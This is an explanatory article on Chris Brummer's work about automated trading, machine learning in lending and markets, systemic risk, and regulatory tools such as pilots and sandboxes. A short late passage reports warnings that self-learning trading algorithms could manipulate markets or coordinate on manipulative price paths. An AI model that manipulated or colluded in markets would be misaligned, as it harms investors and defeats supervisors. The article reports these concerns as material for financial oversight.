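# Chris Brummer on AI, Automated Decisions and Financial Stability

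## 2014 to 2015: automated trading and the decline of traditional gatekeepers

Chris Brummer is an American legal scholar who holds a named chair in financial technology at Georgetown University's law school. His earlier work dealt largely with stock exchanges and with financial rules between countries, a theme of his book *Minilateralism* (2014). In 2014 and 2015 he published two works on how computers were changing US financial markets and the job of the agencies that supervise them. Both concern disintermediation, the replacement or bypassing of established firms that stand between buyers and sellers, or savers and borrowers. US securities law places many of its duties on these firms, and Brummer argues that it becomes less effective as they are replaced or bypassed.

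Brummer practised law at Cravath, Swaine & Moore before he became an academic. According to a Savoy Network biography, he taught at Vanderbilt Law School from 2006 to 2009 and was an academic fellow at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of stock and bond markets, from 2008 to 2009. He joined Georgetown in 2009. From 2013 to 2015 he sat on the National Adjudicatory Council of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. President Obama nominated him in 2016 and again in 2017 as a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, according to *Chris Brummer*, a profile from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

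Georgetown Law's faculty profile, *Chris Brummer*, also lists him as a member of the CFTC's Subcommittee on Virtual Currencies. The CFTC approved that subcommittee in June 2018, along with a separate one on automated trading markets (CFTC, 2018). The profile also lists, without dates, posts on New York State's Virtual Currency Advisory Board and a working group that advises the European Securities and Markets Authority on financial innovation. He served on the Biden-Harris transition team in 2020. He also founded DC Fintech Week, an annual public conference that began in 2017, and the compliance software company Bluprynt.

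The two early works predate most of this. *FinTech* (Brummer and Gorfine, 2014), a paper for the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, lists methods for regulators. *Disruptive Technology and Securities Regulation* (Brummer, 2015), a long article in the Fordham Law Review, gives the theory behind those methods.

### Why securities law relies on gatekeepers

American securities law took its present shape after the stock market crash of 1929. Before the crash, companies had sold worthless shares, brokers had lied about them to earn commissions, and exchanges had listed them with little scrutiny. Congress responded with the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Companies selling securities to the public now had to publish accurate accounts. Broker-dealers (firms that trade for customers, themselves or both) had to register with the SEC, hold a minimum amount of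 capital and, in time, recommend only investments that suited the customer. Exchanges also had to register, and the SEC gained the power to change their rules.

A regulator cannot watch every purchase and sale, but it can watch the few firms that handle nearly all of them, which lawyers call gatekeepers. Brummer said in a 2018 Georgetown Law interview, *Professor Chris Brummer*, that regulators had always had an intermediary to regulate and had pursued investor protection and financial stability through it.

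An example of the arrangement was the specialist on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a dealer in charge of trading in a particular share. When the share's price moved erratically, the specialist had to buy or sell, and federal law limited the specialist's own dealing to what a fair and orderly market required. In return, the specialist saw other people's orders early and could profit from them. A reviewer of Brummer's article recalled in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, that one specialist's seat cost $3 million in the early 2000s.

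Technology had strained this system once before. Between 1964 and the end of 1968, average daily volume on the NYSE rose from just under 5 million shares to nearly 15 million, and brokers who still passed paper certificates by hand could not keep up. Some bought computers in a hurry. Goodbody & Co., the fifth-largest firm on Wall Street, abandoned its manual procedures before its automated ones worked and had to be rescued through a merger. Brummer later returns to the episode to warn that badly installed technology can hurt investors' confidence as much as human error and slowness.

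### How trading and fundraising moved away from them

Computers first took over the execution of trades. In 1984 NASDAQ, the electronic rival of the NYSE, began to let small orders go directly to its dealers by computer. Traders with the right software soon learned to trade against dealers whose quoted prices were moments out of date. Wall Street called these traders bandits. Brummer views them more favorably because the threat of losing money to a faster trader forced dealers to quote more accurate prices.

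The larger change came with algorithmic trading, in which computers also decide what to buy and sell and carry out the trades, often in fractions of a second. Brummer describes algorithms as set procedures that respond to new data according to objectives an investor has fixed beforehand. The simplest sends an order when a price reaches a threshold. Another kind tracks two shares that usually move together and, when the gap between them departs from its historical average, places trades that profit if the gap returns to normal. Some programs split a large order into small pieces to hide it, and rival programs try to detect the pieces. One early design, the "Monster Key", sent artificially large orders because certain exchanges gave larger orders priority whether or not the trades took place.

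Such programs worked poorly with human traders, who made typing errors and acted on impulse, so engineers built markets without them. Island, a network that matched buyers and sellers electronically, opened in 1996. Archipelago followed in 1997 and, when it could not match an order, sent it to another venue. Dark pools let institutions trade large blocks of shares without publicly displaying their orders. By early 2014, about 40 percent of US share trading took place off exchanges.

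The SEC contributed to this shift. In 1997 it made dealers display customers' orders that beat their own quotes. In 2000, a move from pricing shares in fractions to pricing them in pennies cut into dealers' profit on each trade. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, required each order to go to the venue that displayed the best price. To comply, a venue had to continuously track a share's price on every other venue, which no person can do. Brummer concludes that the rule made computer trading a practical necessity and that few people had expected it to displace the trading floor.

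Companies also found their own ways to raise money without the gatekeepers. An SEC exemption, Rule 144A, allows large institutions to resell privately issued securities to one another with little disclosure. In 2006 US companies raised $162 billion from private investors, compared with $154 billion from initial public offerings on the three major exchanges. The JOBS Act of 2012 cleared the way for ordinary investors to buy securities through crowdfunding websites. It also raised from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders a company could have before it had to report publicly. The law caps how much each person may invest through crowdfunding sites instead of requiring the sites to know their customers, as brokers must.

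### Liquidity and sudden falls

Liquidity is the ease with which investors can buy or sell without moving the price. Brummer says automation has made it cheaper on ordinary days, because competition between venues lowered commissions and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. He is concerned about falling markets. Much of the liquidity now comes from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs place and cancel orders in milliseconds. They post orders for profit, which comes partly from exchange rebates, and most have no duty to keep doing so.

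The law still requires "best execution", meaning that brokers must seek the most advantageous terms for a customer's order. Brummer points out that this does not replace the specialist's old duty, because it governs where an order goes when there are prices to choose from and does not require anyone to buy when everyone else is selling. Orders from high-frequency traders can therefore vanish in milliseconds just because the market is falling.

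He connects this weakness to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when shares in some large companies lost nearly all their value within seconds while Apple's traded for nearly $100,000 each. Faulty programs are a separate danger. In August 2012 (Brummer's article has 2013), the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in forty-five minutes after its algorithms behaved unexpectedly.

Brummer gives each episode only a few lines and a footnote. He offers no data on what high-frequency traders did in May 2010, and he does not show that the older duty worked when it was most needed. Specialists were under that duty in October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. This objection does not undermine his narrower legal point that the law used to require designated traders to counter a fall in prices, and for much of the market no longer does.

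Brummer observes that glitches and programming errors have outsize effects when computers drive enormous volumes of trade. He then writes that technology can break up oligopolies and also "generate new sources of systemic risk", the risk that a failure in one firm or market spreads and damages the whole financial system. Systemic risk comes up only in that sentence, and he does not explain how the damage would spread from a trading venue to banks or other markets.

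### What Brummer asked of regulators

Brummer thinks extending the old duties to the new firms is harder than it sounds. Legal categories depend on features that new businesses may lack. Regulators recognise a broker-dealer largely by its commissions, for example, and in 2013 the SEC's staff declined to act against FundersClub, an unregistered website that matched investors with start-ups but took a share of the profits instead of commissions. Congress had also asked the SEC for both tighter safeguards and cheaper fundraising, two goals that conflict. Agencies also had to forecast a rule's effects in great detail before adopting it, and then seldom reviewed it. Such forecasts had been far off for Regulation NMS.

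Brummer therefore asks for changes in method, such as objectives-based regulation, in which the regulator states the result it wants and lets firms decide how to achieve it. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, works in roughly this way. It requires exchanges and similar operators to design, test and monitor the computer systems they depend on. Brummer acknowledges that the approach has a weakness. Best execution was a rule of this type, but without further guidance, brokers interpreted it in ways that suited them, and it gradually lost relevance.

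Brummer also suggests pilots, and sketches one in which the SEC would assign crowdfunding sites to groups at random. Some sites could publish simple facts about entrepreneurs, such as credit scores, others could also screen offerings and advertise that they had done so, and a control group would follow the existing rules. After a year the SEC would compare completed campaigns, the speed of fundraising, complaints and failed ventures, much as drug regulators compare treatments. The SEC was already preparing a pilot on the minimum price steps for smaller companies' shares, with three test groups of 400 stocks each.

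A trial like this can settle questions about everyday performance, but it is less suited to studying crashes, because a year may pass without one. Brummer suggests, in a single sentence, that regulators could address crashes more directly by easing market-making obligations for venues that install "speed bumps" to slow trading, or "off switches" to halt it when a flash crash threatens. The suggestion is part of a wider plan for innovation hubs, in which firms receive guidance or relief in exchange for better safeguards. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had opened a hub for financial start-ups in 2014. The incentive would be weak for many suppliers of liquidity, which by Brummer's own account no longer have market-making obligations, and strongest for firms that the law still requires to trade in a falling market.

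He also wants regulators to write their own algorithms to detect fraud online and measure activity in places like dark pools. All of this costs more than writing fixed rules, and a pilot may double the procedural work. Brummer would keep fixed rules where change is slow or predictable, and save experiments for areas where uncertainty and possible harm are greatest.

The 2014 toolkit presents several of the same ideas for policymakers. Brummer and Daniel Gorfine, a lawyer at the Milken Institute at the time, cover a wider field that includes digital currencies and payments. The automated decisions they discuss include credit models that shorten the wait for a loan, online investment advice and, in one sentence, algorithmic trading. Their concerns about the growing use of data are cybersecurity, privacy, transparency and insider trading, but not systemic risk.

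A few of their proposals still bear on automated decisions. They would have regulators start with broad principles while an innovation is poorly understood and add detailed rules as it matures. They favour judging firms by measured results instead of prescribing a design. That would suit a credit model, because a supervisor can count refusals and defaults without reading the code, although Brummer and Gorfine do not make this connection. They also take up "Algorithmic Regulation", an idea from the technology writer Tim O'Reilly, whose example is a digital road sign that changes the speed limit with weather and road conditions. The idea concerns how regulators might use data to revise their rules, and has little to do with controlling the programs that trade or lend. Brummer and Gorfine concede its main drawback, that firms find it hard to plan around rules that keep changing.

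### Programs that learn

Machine learning, meaning programs that find patterns in data and adjust their own behaviour as new data arrives, is almost absent from both works. Brummer has a heading on "Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence", but he mostly uses "artificial intelligence" for software that executes or routes orders. He notes in one sentence that some programs sift data for the most relevant inputs and learn from the actions of other traders, but he does not follow this up. The strategies he then describes all carry out methods that a person devised in advance. The toolkit mentions proprietary credit models without discussing whether they learn.

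A program that learns is much harder to supervise than one with fixed instructions. When a fixed program goes wrong, investigators can look for the faulty instruction. A learning program can go wrong without one because it was trained on misleading data, and an examiner who has read every line of its code may still be unable to predict its next trade. Brummer and Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, addressed this problem in 2019.

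## 2019: how machine learning could spread errors through markets

Brummer and Yadav published *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma* in the Georgetown Law Journal in 2019. They argue that financial technology, or fintech, differs from earlier waves of innovation because it depends on vast amounts of unfamiliar data, uses machine learning, and involves many small technology firms that each supply one piece of a financial service. Many commentators at the time saw fintech as just the latest stage in a long history of innovation.

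Brummer and Yadav see three dangers in machine learning. Programs may act on bad data and amplify its effects. They may fail, or have to withdraw from the market, in conditions their designers did not foresee. Regulators may also not understand the programs well enough to write suitable rules. Brummer and Yadav collected no data of their own, and support each point with reasoning, news reports and other researchers' studies.

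### Bad data and automatic reactions

Lenders used to judge a borrower mainly by income, debts and credit history. Brummer and Yadav describe newer lenders that also use alternative data, including social media activity, shopping habits, exam scores and even the punctuation in text messages. Some require borrowers to install an app that collects data from their phones, such as contacts. Brummer and Yadav see a benefit in this, because people without a conventional credit history may be able to borrow for the first time.

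But such data comes from many scattered sources and may be out of date, ambiguous or forged. A program that relies on it will produce unreliable results. The program also acts before anyone checks the facts, so a false report can lead directly to trades or loans. If several programs draw on the same report, they can all make the same mistake at once.

For example, on April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 1 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the report. Brummer and Yadav mention this episode only in footnotes and do not show how much of the selling came from trading programs, but it supports their claim that false information can move a whole market before anyone has checked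 it.

The market recovered quickly because the truth was easy to establish. Errors in lending can last much longer. If a model wrongly treats a pattern in phone records as a sign of reliability, the lender may learn of the mistake only when borrowers default months or years later. Until then, the lender will keep making similar loans.

Brummer and Yadav also cite Austin Gerig's unpublished 2015 paper, which found that high-frequency trading synchronises prices, so information travels quickly from one security to others whether or not it is true. They cite a 2014 study of computer trading in currencies, by Alain Chaboud and colleagues, for the point that programs can amplify price movements. Chaboud and colleagues also found that the programs' strategies were highly correlated, but that this did not appear to harm the market on average. Their result weakens any general claim that similar programs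 make markets worse, although an average is weak evidence about rare crises.

Both studies, like the figures Brummer and Yadav give for the scale of high-frequency trading, concern automated trading, much of which follows fixed rules. By those figures, high-frequency trading made up roughly 50 to 70 percent of share trading and more than half of trading in US government bonds. The evidence for their first danger is therefore mostly about speed and automation. They offer much less evidence on whether programs that learn are more easily misled than programs that do not.

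### Conditions the designers did not foresee

A program relies on its designers' assumptions about how markets behave, and a learning program also relies on past data. Brummer and Yadav argue that when conditions change sharply, the program may make harmful trades or its operator may have to withdraw it. Either can deepen a crisis, because harmful trades add to the disorder and withdrawal leaves fewer buyers. Brummer made a similar point in 2015 about high-frequency traders, who can cancel their orders as prices fall.

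The main example is Betterment, a "robo-adviser" that uses algorithms to invest its clients' savings. Betterment managed $4.8 billion when Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016. It temporarily halted trading as markets fell after the vote. Brummer and Yadav later cite the halt to illustrate how hard it is to design algorithms for unexpected events.

Their own introduction, however, describes the halt as the company's choice to spare its clients the higher trading costs of a volatile market. Regulators were concerned about whether Betterment had told customers clearly enough when it might restrict their trading. Nothing in this account shows that an algorithm failed, though the case does show that a firm may prefer to suspend an automated service during turmoil. The $4.8 billion involved was far too little for the suspension to endanger the US market.

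An unpublished 2015 study by Vikas Raman and colleagues provides somewhat better support. It compared people and machines as suppliers of liquidity, and Brummer and Yadav cite it for the finding that people may cope much better in difficult conditions that call for improvised responses. They add that new products are hard to test for such conditions. A two-year-old lending model has no record from the last recession, and its designers may not know enough to simulate its behaviour in the next one.

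Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, explain why more data may not solve this problem. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, first issued in 2023, they note that a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43. Crises share broad causes, such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safe assets, but differ in their details. Before 2008, for example, the authorities did not know that they most needed data on how banks packaged risky mortgages and which parts they kept.

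Danielsson and Uthemann also distinguish between risk that analysts can measure from past prices and risk that arises as firms react to one another. The latter becomes visible only under extreme stress, when each firm tries to protect itself. A model may therefore perform well for years on ordinary data and still be a poor guide in a panic. This argument is a firmer basis for the second danger than the Betterment case.

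### Model risk and the "black box"

The third danger concerns supervision. Brummer and Yadav use the term "model risk" for the possibility that a program represents the world inaccurately. Every model contains assumptions, numerical settings and decision rules, any of which may be wrong. For instance, a lending model might assume that borrowers act rationally, when biases and habits also affect how they repay.

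Banks faced model risk long before machine learning, which adds a new difficulty because the model an examiner tests in January may be noticeably different by June. Brummer and Yadav call such a program a "black box" for regulators because its outputs are hard to predict and hard to correct in real time. Analysing it is also expensive. An agency with few specialists may come to depend on the firms it supervises to interpret their own data, which could make it too sympathetic to them.

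The paper cites one opposing view in a footnote but does not answer it. Vijay Pande, a technology investor, argued in The New York Times in January 2018 that AI's black box is "nothing to fear", since human judgement is a black box too. Doctors, for example, cannot fully explain how they reach a diagnosis. The comparison has some force in lending, because a loan officer may not know why one applicant seemed more trustworthy than another. But a supervisor can test a model by running thousands of invented applications through it and seeing which ones it rejects.

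Pande's reply works better for individual decisions than for financial stability, because a thousand copies of one model will all make the same mistake, while a thousand loan officers will make many different ones. Tests with invented applications may also miss the model's mistake, because examiners have to think of the conditions in which it fails.

Later work ranks this third danger highly. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. They rank eleven features of existing AI that can worsen systemic risk by importance, and put the difficulty of monitoring complex systems first. The ranking is based on expert judgement about how harm could arise, not on measurements of past harm.

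Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised the same problem in a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he said developers struggle to make models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". His view is not entirely independent of the 2019 argument, since Brummer and Yadav thank him, then a professor, for comments and discussion about their article.

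### One error along a chain of lending decisions

Before the 2008 crisis, bankers used computers to analyse home and car loans, but people decided which loans to package and sell to investors. Brummer and Yadav also foresee AI that would link these stages. It would first choose borrowers, partly by using alternative data. It would then use their expected repayments to work out what protection the bank needed, and buy it, for example through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Finally, it might invest the bank's surplus cash from the loans in commercial property or the debt of developing countries.

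The paper does not trace an error through this chain, but one could spread as follows. Suppose the model expects 2 percent of borrowers to default and the true figure is 6 percent. The bank lends to too many people. It also buys too little protection, because the same estimate determines how much it needs. It then commits money to investments that it expected to fund from repayments that never arrive. When separate teams make these decisions, one of them may question the estimate, but a single automated system leaves fewer chances for anyone to do so.

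Lenders were already using AI before the 2019 forecast. Barr recalled in a 2025 Federal Reserve speech that in 1997 Susan Phillips, then a Fed governor, had described the use of AI in approving consumer loans. The forecast's new element was the automatic link from lending to hedging and investment, and such systems still do not appear to be typical. Cecchetti and colleagues summarise surveys by European regulators in a shorter paper of January 2026, also called *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. Banks most often used AI for customer support, fraud detection, anti-money-laundering checks and grouping clients. Asset managers used it mainly to support decisions that people made.

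### Why shared errors do not cancel out

An error at one bank threatens the whole system mainly if that bank is very large or if others make the same error. In a correlated failure, many firms make the same error because they share data, models or suppliers. Brummer and Yadav touch on this when they warn that several programs may use the same bad information, but they do not develop the idea for firms that share a model.

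A short calculation, which is not Brummer's or Yadav's, shows why sharing matters. Suppose n lenders each use a model to estimate the same default rate. Each model is right on average but misses by some amount in any given year. The variance s² is the average squared size of the miss. The correlation r between any two models' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average error is then:

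s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding more models shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With 20 models and unrelated errors, the variance falls to 0.05s², so the group's typical error is about 22 percent of a single model's. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 0.81s² and the typical error is 90 percent of a single model's. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring the variance below 0.8s².

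The calculation treats all lenders as equally important and covers only errors in their estimates. A shared error is much more dangerous if the lenders have borrowed heavily and must all sell the same assets to repay their debts. The calculation still shows that 20 different suppliers provide little protection if they train similar models on similar data.

Recent warnings focus on this problem. Barr spoke in Milan on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he described traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, and warned that reliance on AI models could produce herd-like behaviour that disrupts markets. Cecchetti and colleagues rank model uniformity third among their eleven features. They reason that firms with similar models will take similar risks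 and react alike to a shock. In their January 2026 paper, they add that a run could start before any disaster happens. If many models have understated the same remote risk, news that it is larger than estimated may be enough to make everyone sell.

Securities regulators and other economists have reached similar conclusions. The Canadian Securities Administrators, which brings together Canada's provincial regulators, said in its systemic risk report for 2025 that heavy reliance on a few AI models could harm liquidity and affect volatility, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*. Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* (2025) reports that two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warned that the public's use of AI to invest could encourage herd behaviour. These statements show wide agreement that the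 mechanism is plausible, but they are not independent measurements of it.

Reuters reported that 87 percent of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report named AI as a salient risk. That figure is easy to misread because it covers a range of worries, including cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies, and a fall in share prices if those companies' earnings slowed. Barr added other concerns in his speech, including herding by similar trading models.

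Barr also said that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets and that AI agents could speed up bank runs by moving customers' deposits. Manipulation by algorithms does not fit any of the three dangers from 2019 very well, because it requires neither bad data nor a program that breaks down. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says in The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) that algorithms can coordinate on a manipulative path of prices, creating bubbles that lead to crashes. Profitable programs may therefore cause instability too.

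### Many small suppliers or a few large ones

Brummer and Yadav expect weaknesses between firms to come mainly from the large number of small suppliers. Established Wall Street firms used to handle most stages of a transaction themselves. By 2019, one company might build the app that collects a borrower's data, another might make the loan and a third might buy it. Brummer and Yadav call this fragmentation. Every system has to exchange data with the next one, and a fault in any of them can interrupt the whole service.

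Small firms may also lack the money to check their data and algorithms properly, or to survive a costly mistake. No single firm has much reason to monitor the entire chain. Longer chains also fail more often, as another example that is not from the paper shows. If a service depends on five suppliers that each work 99 percent of the time, and their faults are unrelated, the service works only about 95 percent of the time.

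The opposite problem is concentration, in which many institutions depend on the same few suppliers. Brummer and Yadav do not warn of it in this part of the article. They present cloud storage mainly as a cheap way for firms to keep data on another company's servers instead of buying and maintaining their own. They also write that an app for loans between individuals must connect with credit bureaus such as Equifax or TransUnion, but only to show that systems must be compatible. The example still bears on concentration, because three large bureaus dominate US consumer credit reporting and an error at one could reach a great many lenders.

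Later writers give concentration much more weight. Cecchetti and colleagues rank it second, above model uniformity, because a few AI providers could become single points of failure. They explain in their January 2026 paper that building a competing language model is prohibitively expensive and that customers would find it costly to switch if their provider suffered a software fault or a cyberattack. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few vendors to dominate because the business depends on scarce computing power, skilled staff and data, which favour large companies. If regulators rely on the same vendors, they may notice a shared weakness only after a crisis has begun. In November 2026, Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, also named concentration among technology providers as a risk, EconoTimes reported.

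A market can be both fragmented and concentrated. Hundreds of small lenders may compete for customers while renting computers from the same cloud company and building on the same AI model. The 2019 article describes the lenders' side of this arrangement well but contains little about the cloud and AI companies that supply them. Cecchetti and colleagues note that financial supervisors have no authority over the main developers of AI.

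## 2019: the conflict between regulatory goals and what supervisors should do

Machine learning can spread the effects of bad data, break down in unfamiliar conditions and leave supervisors unable to predict what a program will do. In the same article, Brummer and Yadav ask why regulators find it hard to write rules for such risks. Their hypothesis, the innovation trilemma, is that a regulator can achieve at most two of three goals: providing clear rules, maintaining market integrity and encouraging financial innovation. They use it to judge four methods that regulators were already trying, then propose three additions.

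### What each pair of goals gives up

Market integrity covers honest dealing with customers and the stability of the financial system. It depends on disclosure, rules against fraud, enough capital for firms to survive losses, and a credible threat of punishment. Innovation means new products, business practices and technologies that help people raise money, spread risk or detect fraud. Clear rules are easy to understand, anticipate and apply. Brummer and Yadav, who also call this "rules simplicity", treat it as a goal in its own right because it makes the law predictable and helps small firms that cannot afford much legal advice.

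Each pair of goals involves a tradeoff, as an invented lending example illustrates. A regulator that chooses clear rules and market integrity must rely on broad bans, such as a ban on judging borrowers by anything except income and credit history. Every lender would understand the ban, but people without a credit history would lose a chance to borrow. A regulator that chooses clear rules and innovation must keep its rules light, perhaps letting lenders use any data they disclose, and accept more bad loans. A regulator that chooses market integrity and innovation needs a complicated set of rules and exemptions for different data, loans and lenders, which makes compliance expensive, especially for small firms.

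### Four periods of US history

The evidence for the trilemma is historical. In the 1920s the government imposed few rules while investors borrowed heavily to buy shares, and the crash of 1929 followed. The New Deal put market integrity first. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, for example, barred ordinary banks from underwriting securities. From the 1980s, computers helped banks package loans for sale to investors and trade credit default swaps. Congress let banks and securities firms combine in 1999, and in 2000 it exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. Those derivatives contributed to the 2008 crisis. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ran to 848 pages and led to nearly 22,000 pages of regulatory material.

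The same history might show only that voters tolerate loose rules in a boom and demand strict ones after a crash. Brummer and Yadav acknowledge this objection, but reply that each change in policy also responds to what the previous policy gave up, since unchecked innovation leads to demands for safety and the bans that follow hold back innovation. The reply is plausible, but it does not rule out the political explanation, because we would expect strict rules after a crash in either case.

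Some of the periods also fit the trilemma better than others. The liberalisation around 2000 fits best, because policymakers said they wanted all three goals and lost market integrity, but one failed attempt cannot show that every attempt must fail. Under Dodd-Frank, by Brummer and Yadav's account, the rules were complex and many of the law's supporters distrusted innovation, so regulators were pursuing only one of the three goals. None of the four periods clearly shows a regulator achieving both integrity and innovation by accepting complex rules, so that part of the trilemma is supported only by reasoning.

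### Why learning programs sharpen the conflict

Regulators can write a simple rule most easily when they can measure the danger. They can limit how much a bank borrows, for instance, because they know roughly how debt magnifies losses. They don't know this about a new credit model that uses unfamiliar data and changes as more data arrives, so they cannot say in advance which behaviour to forbid or how much harm the model might do.

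Detailed rules for many different cases also weigh more heavily on small firms, because compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to a firm's size. A hypothetical compliance programme that costs $1 million a year would take 10 percent of the revenue of a lender with $10 million in revenue, but 0.1 percent for one with $1 billion. Brummer and Yadav also consider small firms riskier, so the firms that most need supervision may be the least able to pay for it. Some will leave the market and take good ideas with them, and others will break rules they do not understand.

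Some simple rules would still work, such as requiring a fixed amount of capital for every loan, whichever model approved it. But the regulator would have to guess the amount. Lenders could fail if it was too low, and useful loans would become unprofitable if it was too high. This argument from uncertainty supports the trilemma better than the history does.

### Four methods regulators were trying

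Brummer and Yadav arrange the methods along a spectrum, from informal guidance through pilots and licences to regulatory sandboxes. The methods differ most in how much the regulator learns from them.

Informal guidance includes speeches, published advice and no-action letters, in which an agency's staff say they would not recommend enforcement against a particular plan. In 2017 the SEC's staff advised robo-advisers to tell clients that an algorithm helped manage their money. Guidance is quick and cheap, but information flows mainly from the regulator to the firms. The agency usually learns how a product behaves only after permitting it. A no-action letter also protects only the firm that asked for it and offers no guarantee.

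In a pilot, the regulator runs or oversees a test and studies the results before it writes a permanent rule. The SEC's pilot on price steps for smaller companies' shares, which Brummer had discussed while it was in preparation, began in October 2016. The test groups moved to five-cent steps, while a control group of about 1,400 stocks kept one-cent steps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects US borrowers and other customers, invited firms to propose their own tests. One came from the tax preparer H&R Block, which studied ways to encourage customers to save part of their refunds. A pilot can produce good evidence, but a firm that takes part does not know whether the regulator will allow the product afterwards.

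A licence lets a regulator examine a firm before it enters the market and set conditions on what it does. Some licences follow fixed rules, such as the SEC's crowdfunding rules, which let a start-up raise about $1 million a year from the public if it makes certain disclosures. Such limits are clear, but they may drive away the best companies. Brummer and Yadav cite the law professor Usha Rodrigues, who argued that strong companies would raise money from professional investors and leave the public with the "lemons".

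Other licences leave more to the regulator's judgement. In 2018 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began accepting applications for a special charter that would free fintech firms from many differing state laws. Critics complained that the OCC had not explained how it would evaluate or supervise applicants, and state regulators sued. A federal court ruled in October 2019 that the OCC could not charter firms that took no deposits. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2021 because New York's regulator had not yet suffered any harm.

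Howell Jackson (2020), in *The Nature of the Fintech Firm*, gives another reason for the weak demand. A fintech lender can contract with an existing bank, which formally makes the loans and then transfers them to the lender. The lender gains some of a bank's legal advantages without the supervision, so it has little reason to apply for a charter.

A regulatory sandbox combines parts of the other methods. Selected firms test products on real customers under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) admits firms in small groups and may waive rules that are too burdensome. Australia allowed firms to operate without a licence for twelve months, with at most 200 retail clients and A$5 million of customer exposure. Hong Kong's banking sandbox admitted only authorised banks, so a start-up had to partner with one.

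These limits protect the public, but they also restrict what the regulator can learn. Brummer and Yadav doubt that advice tested on 200 clients will work as well for a much larger, more varied group. They ask what would happen if a robo-adviser steered a large part of the population into similarly risky funds. They also warn that countries competing for new businesses may approve weak products too quickly.

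Later evidence has not settled these doubts. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Hilary Allen (2025) reviewed the first decade of these schemes, which more than 50 countries had adopted by then. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, had found that the UK sandbox helped young firms to raise capital and innovate. Allen points out that such results do not show whether consumers or financial stability benefited. She adds that participants are unrepresentative of the wider market and that close contact with them may make regulators too sympathetic. In *The Sandbox Paradox*, Knight and Mitchell (2020) also consider the danger that special treatment for selected firms will distort competition and encourage cronyism.

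### A lender with a self-adjusting credit model

The following example does not come from the article. A lender wants to use a credit model that adjusts itself as borrowers repay or default. The model predicts that 2 percent of borrowers will default, but the true figure is 3 percent. Nineteen other lenders use the same supplier's model and make the same error.

If the lender asks for a no-action letter, the agency's staff may notice an obvious legal problem, such as a failure to tell borrowers what data the model uses, but they will have no default records to check the 2 percent against. Their answer will also depend on the lender's description of the model, and that description will become less accurate as the model adjusts. They may never learn about the other nineteen lenders.

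In a pilot, the regulator could assign applicants at random to the new model or to an older method and compare the results. Given enough time, it might find that the new model underestimates defaults. But if the comparison group is other lenders that use the same supplier, both groups will make the same mistake, so their results will look alike. The regulator will also learn little from a pilot in a good year about how the model would perform in a recession.

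A licence would let the regulator reject a lender with too little capital and require notice of major changes to its model. A single review at the start could miss an error that developed later. If every application had to name the model's supplier, the regulator could see when twenty lenders relied on the same one. It would still miss lenders that avoided the licence by working through a bank, unless the bank's supervisor asked about them.

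In a sandbox with 200 borrowers, the lender should see about four defaults if the model is right and six if the true rate is 3 percent. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. If borrowers default independently, a true rate of 3 percent will produce four or fewer defaults about 28 percent of the time, and even six would not look alarming. Many of the loans may also still be outstanding when a twelve-month test ends.

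Combining the results of all twenty lenders would reveal an error that twenty separate tests could miss. Among 4,000 borrowers, the regulator would expect 80 defaults if the model were right and about 120 if the true rate were 3 percent, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Even the combined data would not show what happens if all twenty lenders discover the error together and stop lending. Borrowers who had expected to refinance would then default too, and losses would exceed anything in the test. A sandbox deliberately keeps each firm too small to affect the market, so it cannot reproduce this reaction. Saule Omarova, another law professor, makes a similar criticism of fintech regulation more broadly in *Technology v. Technocracy* (2020). She argues that regulators have responded to system-wide changes in finance mainly at the level of individual firms and transactions,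 and calls for reforms to the financial system's structure.

### Cooperation, common standards and industry codes

Brummer and Yadav's proposals address part of this problem. They want domestic agencies to share information and expertise. For example, the SEC might supervise how a robo-adviser treats investors, while the Federal Reserve considers whether the failure of the largest robo-advisers could endanger the financial system. They also suggest letting a firm apply to several agencies at once for a joint decision. The firm's savings would let the agencies impose stricter safety rules without driving it away.

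They admit that agencies have fought over their powers for decades and have different priorities, but they take some encouragement from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis to bring US financial regulators together. In the lending example, cooperation would help only if the agencies collected the right facts, including each model's supplier and its default records in a common format. The proposal does not go into that much detail.

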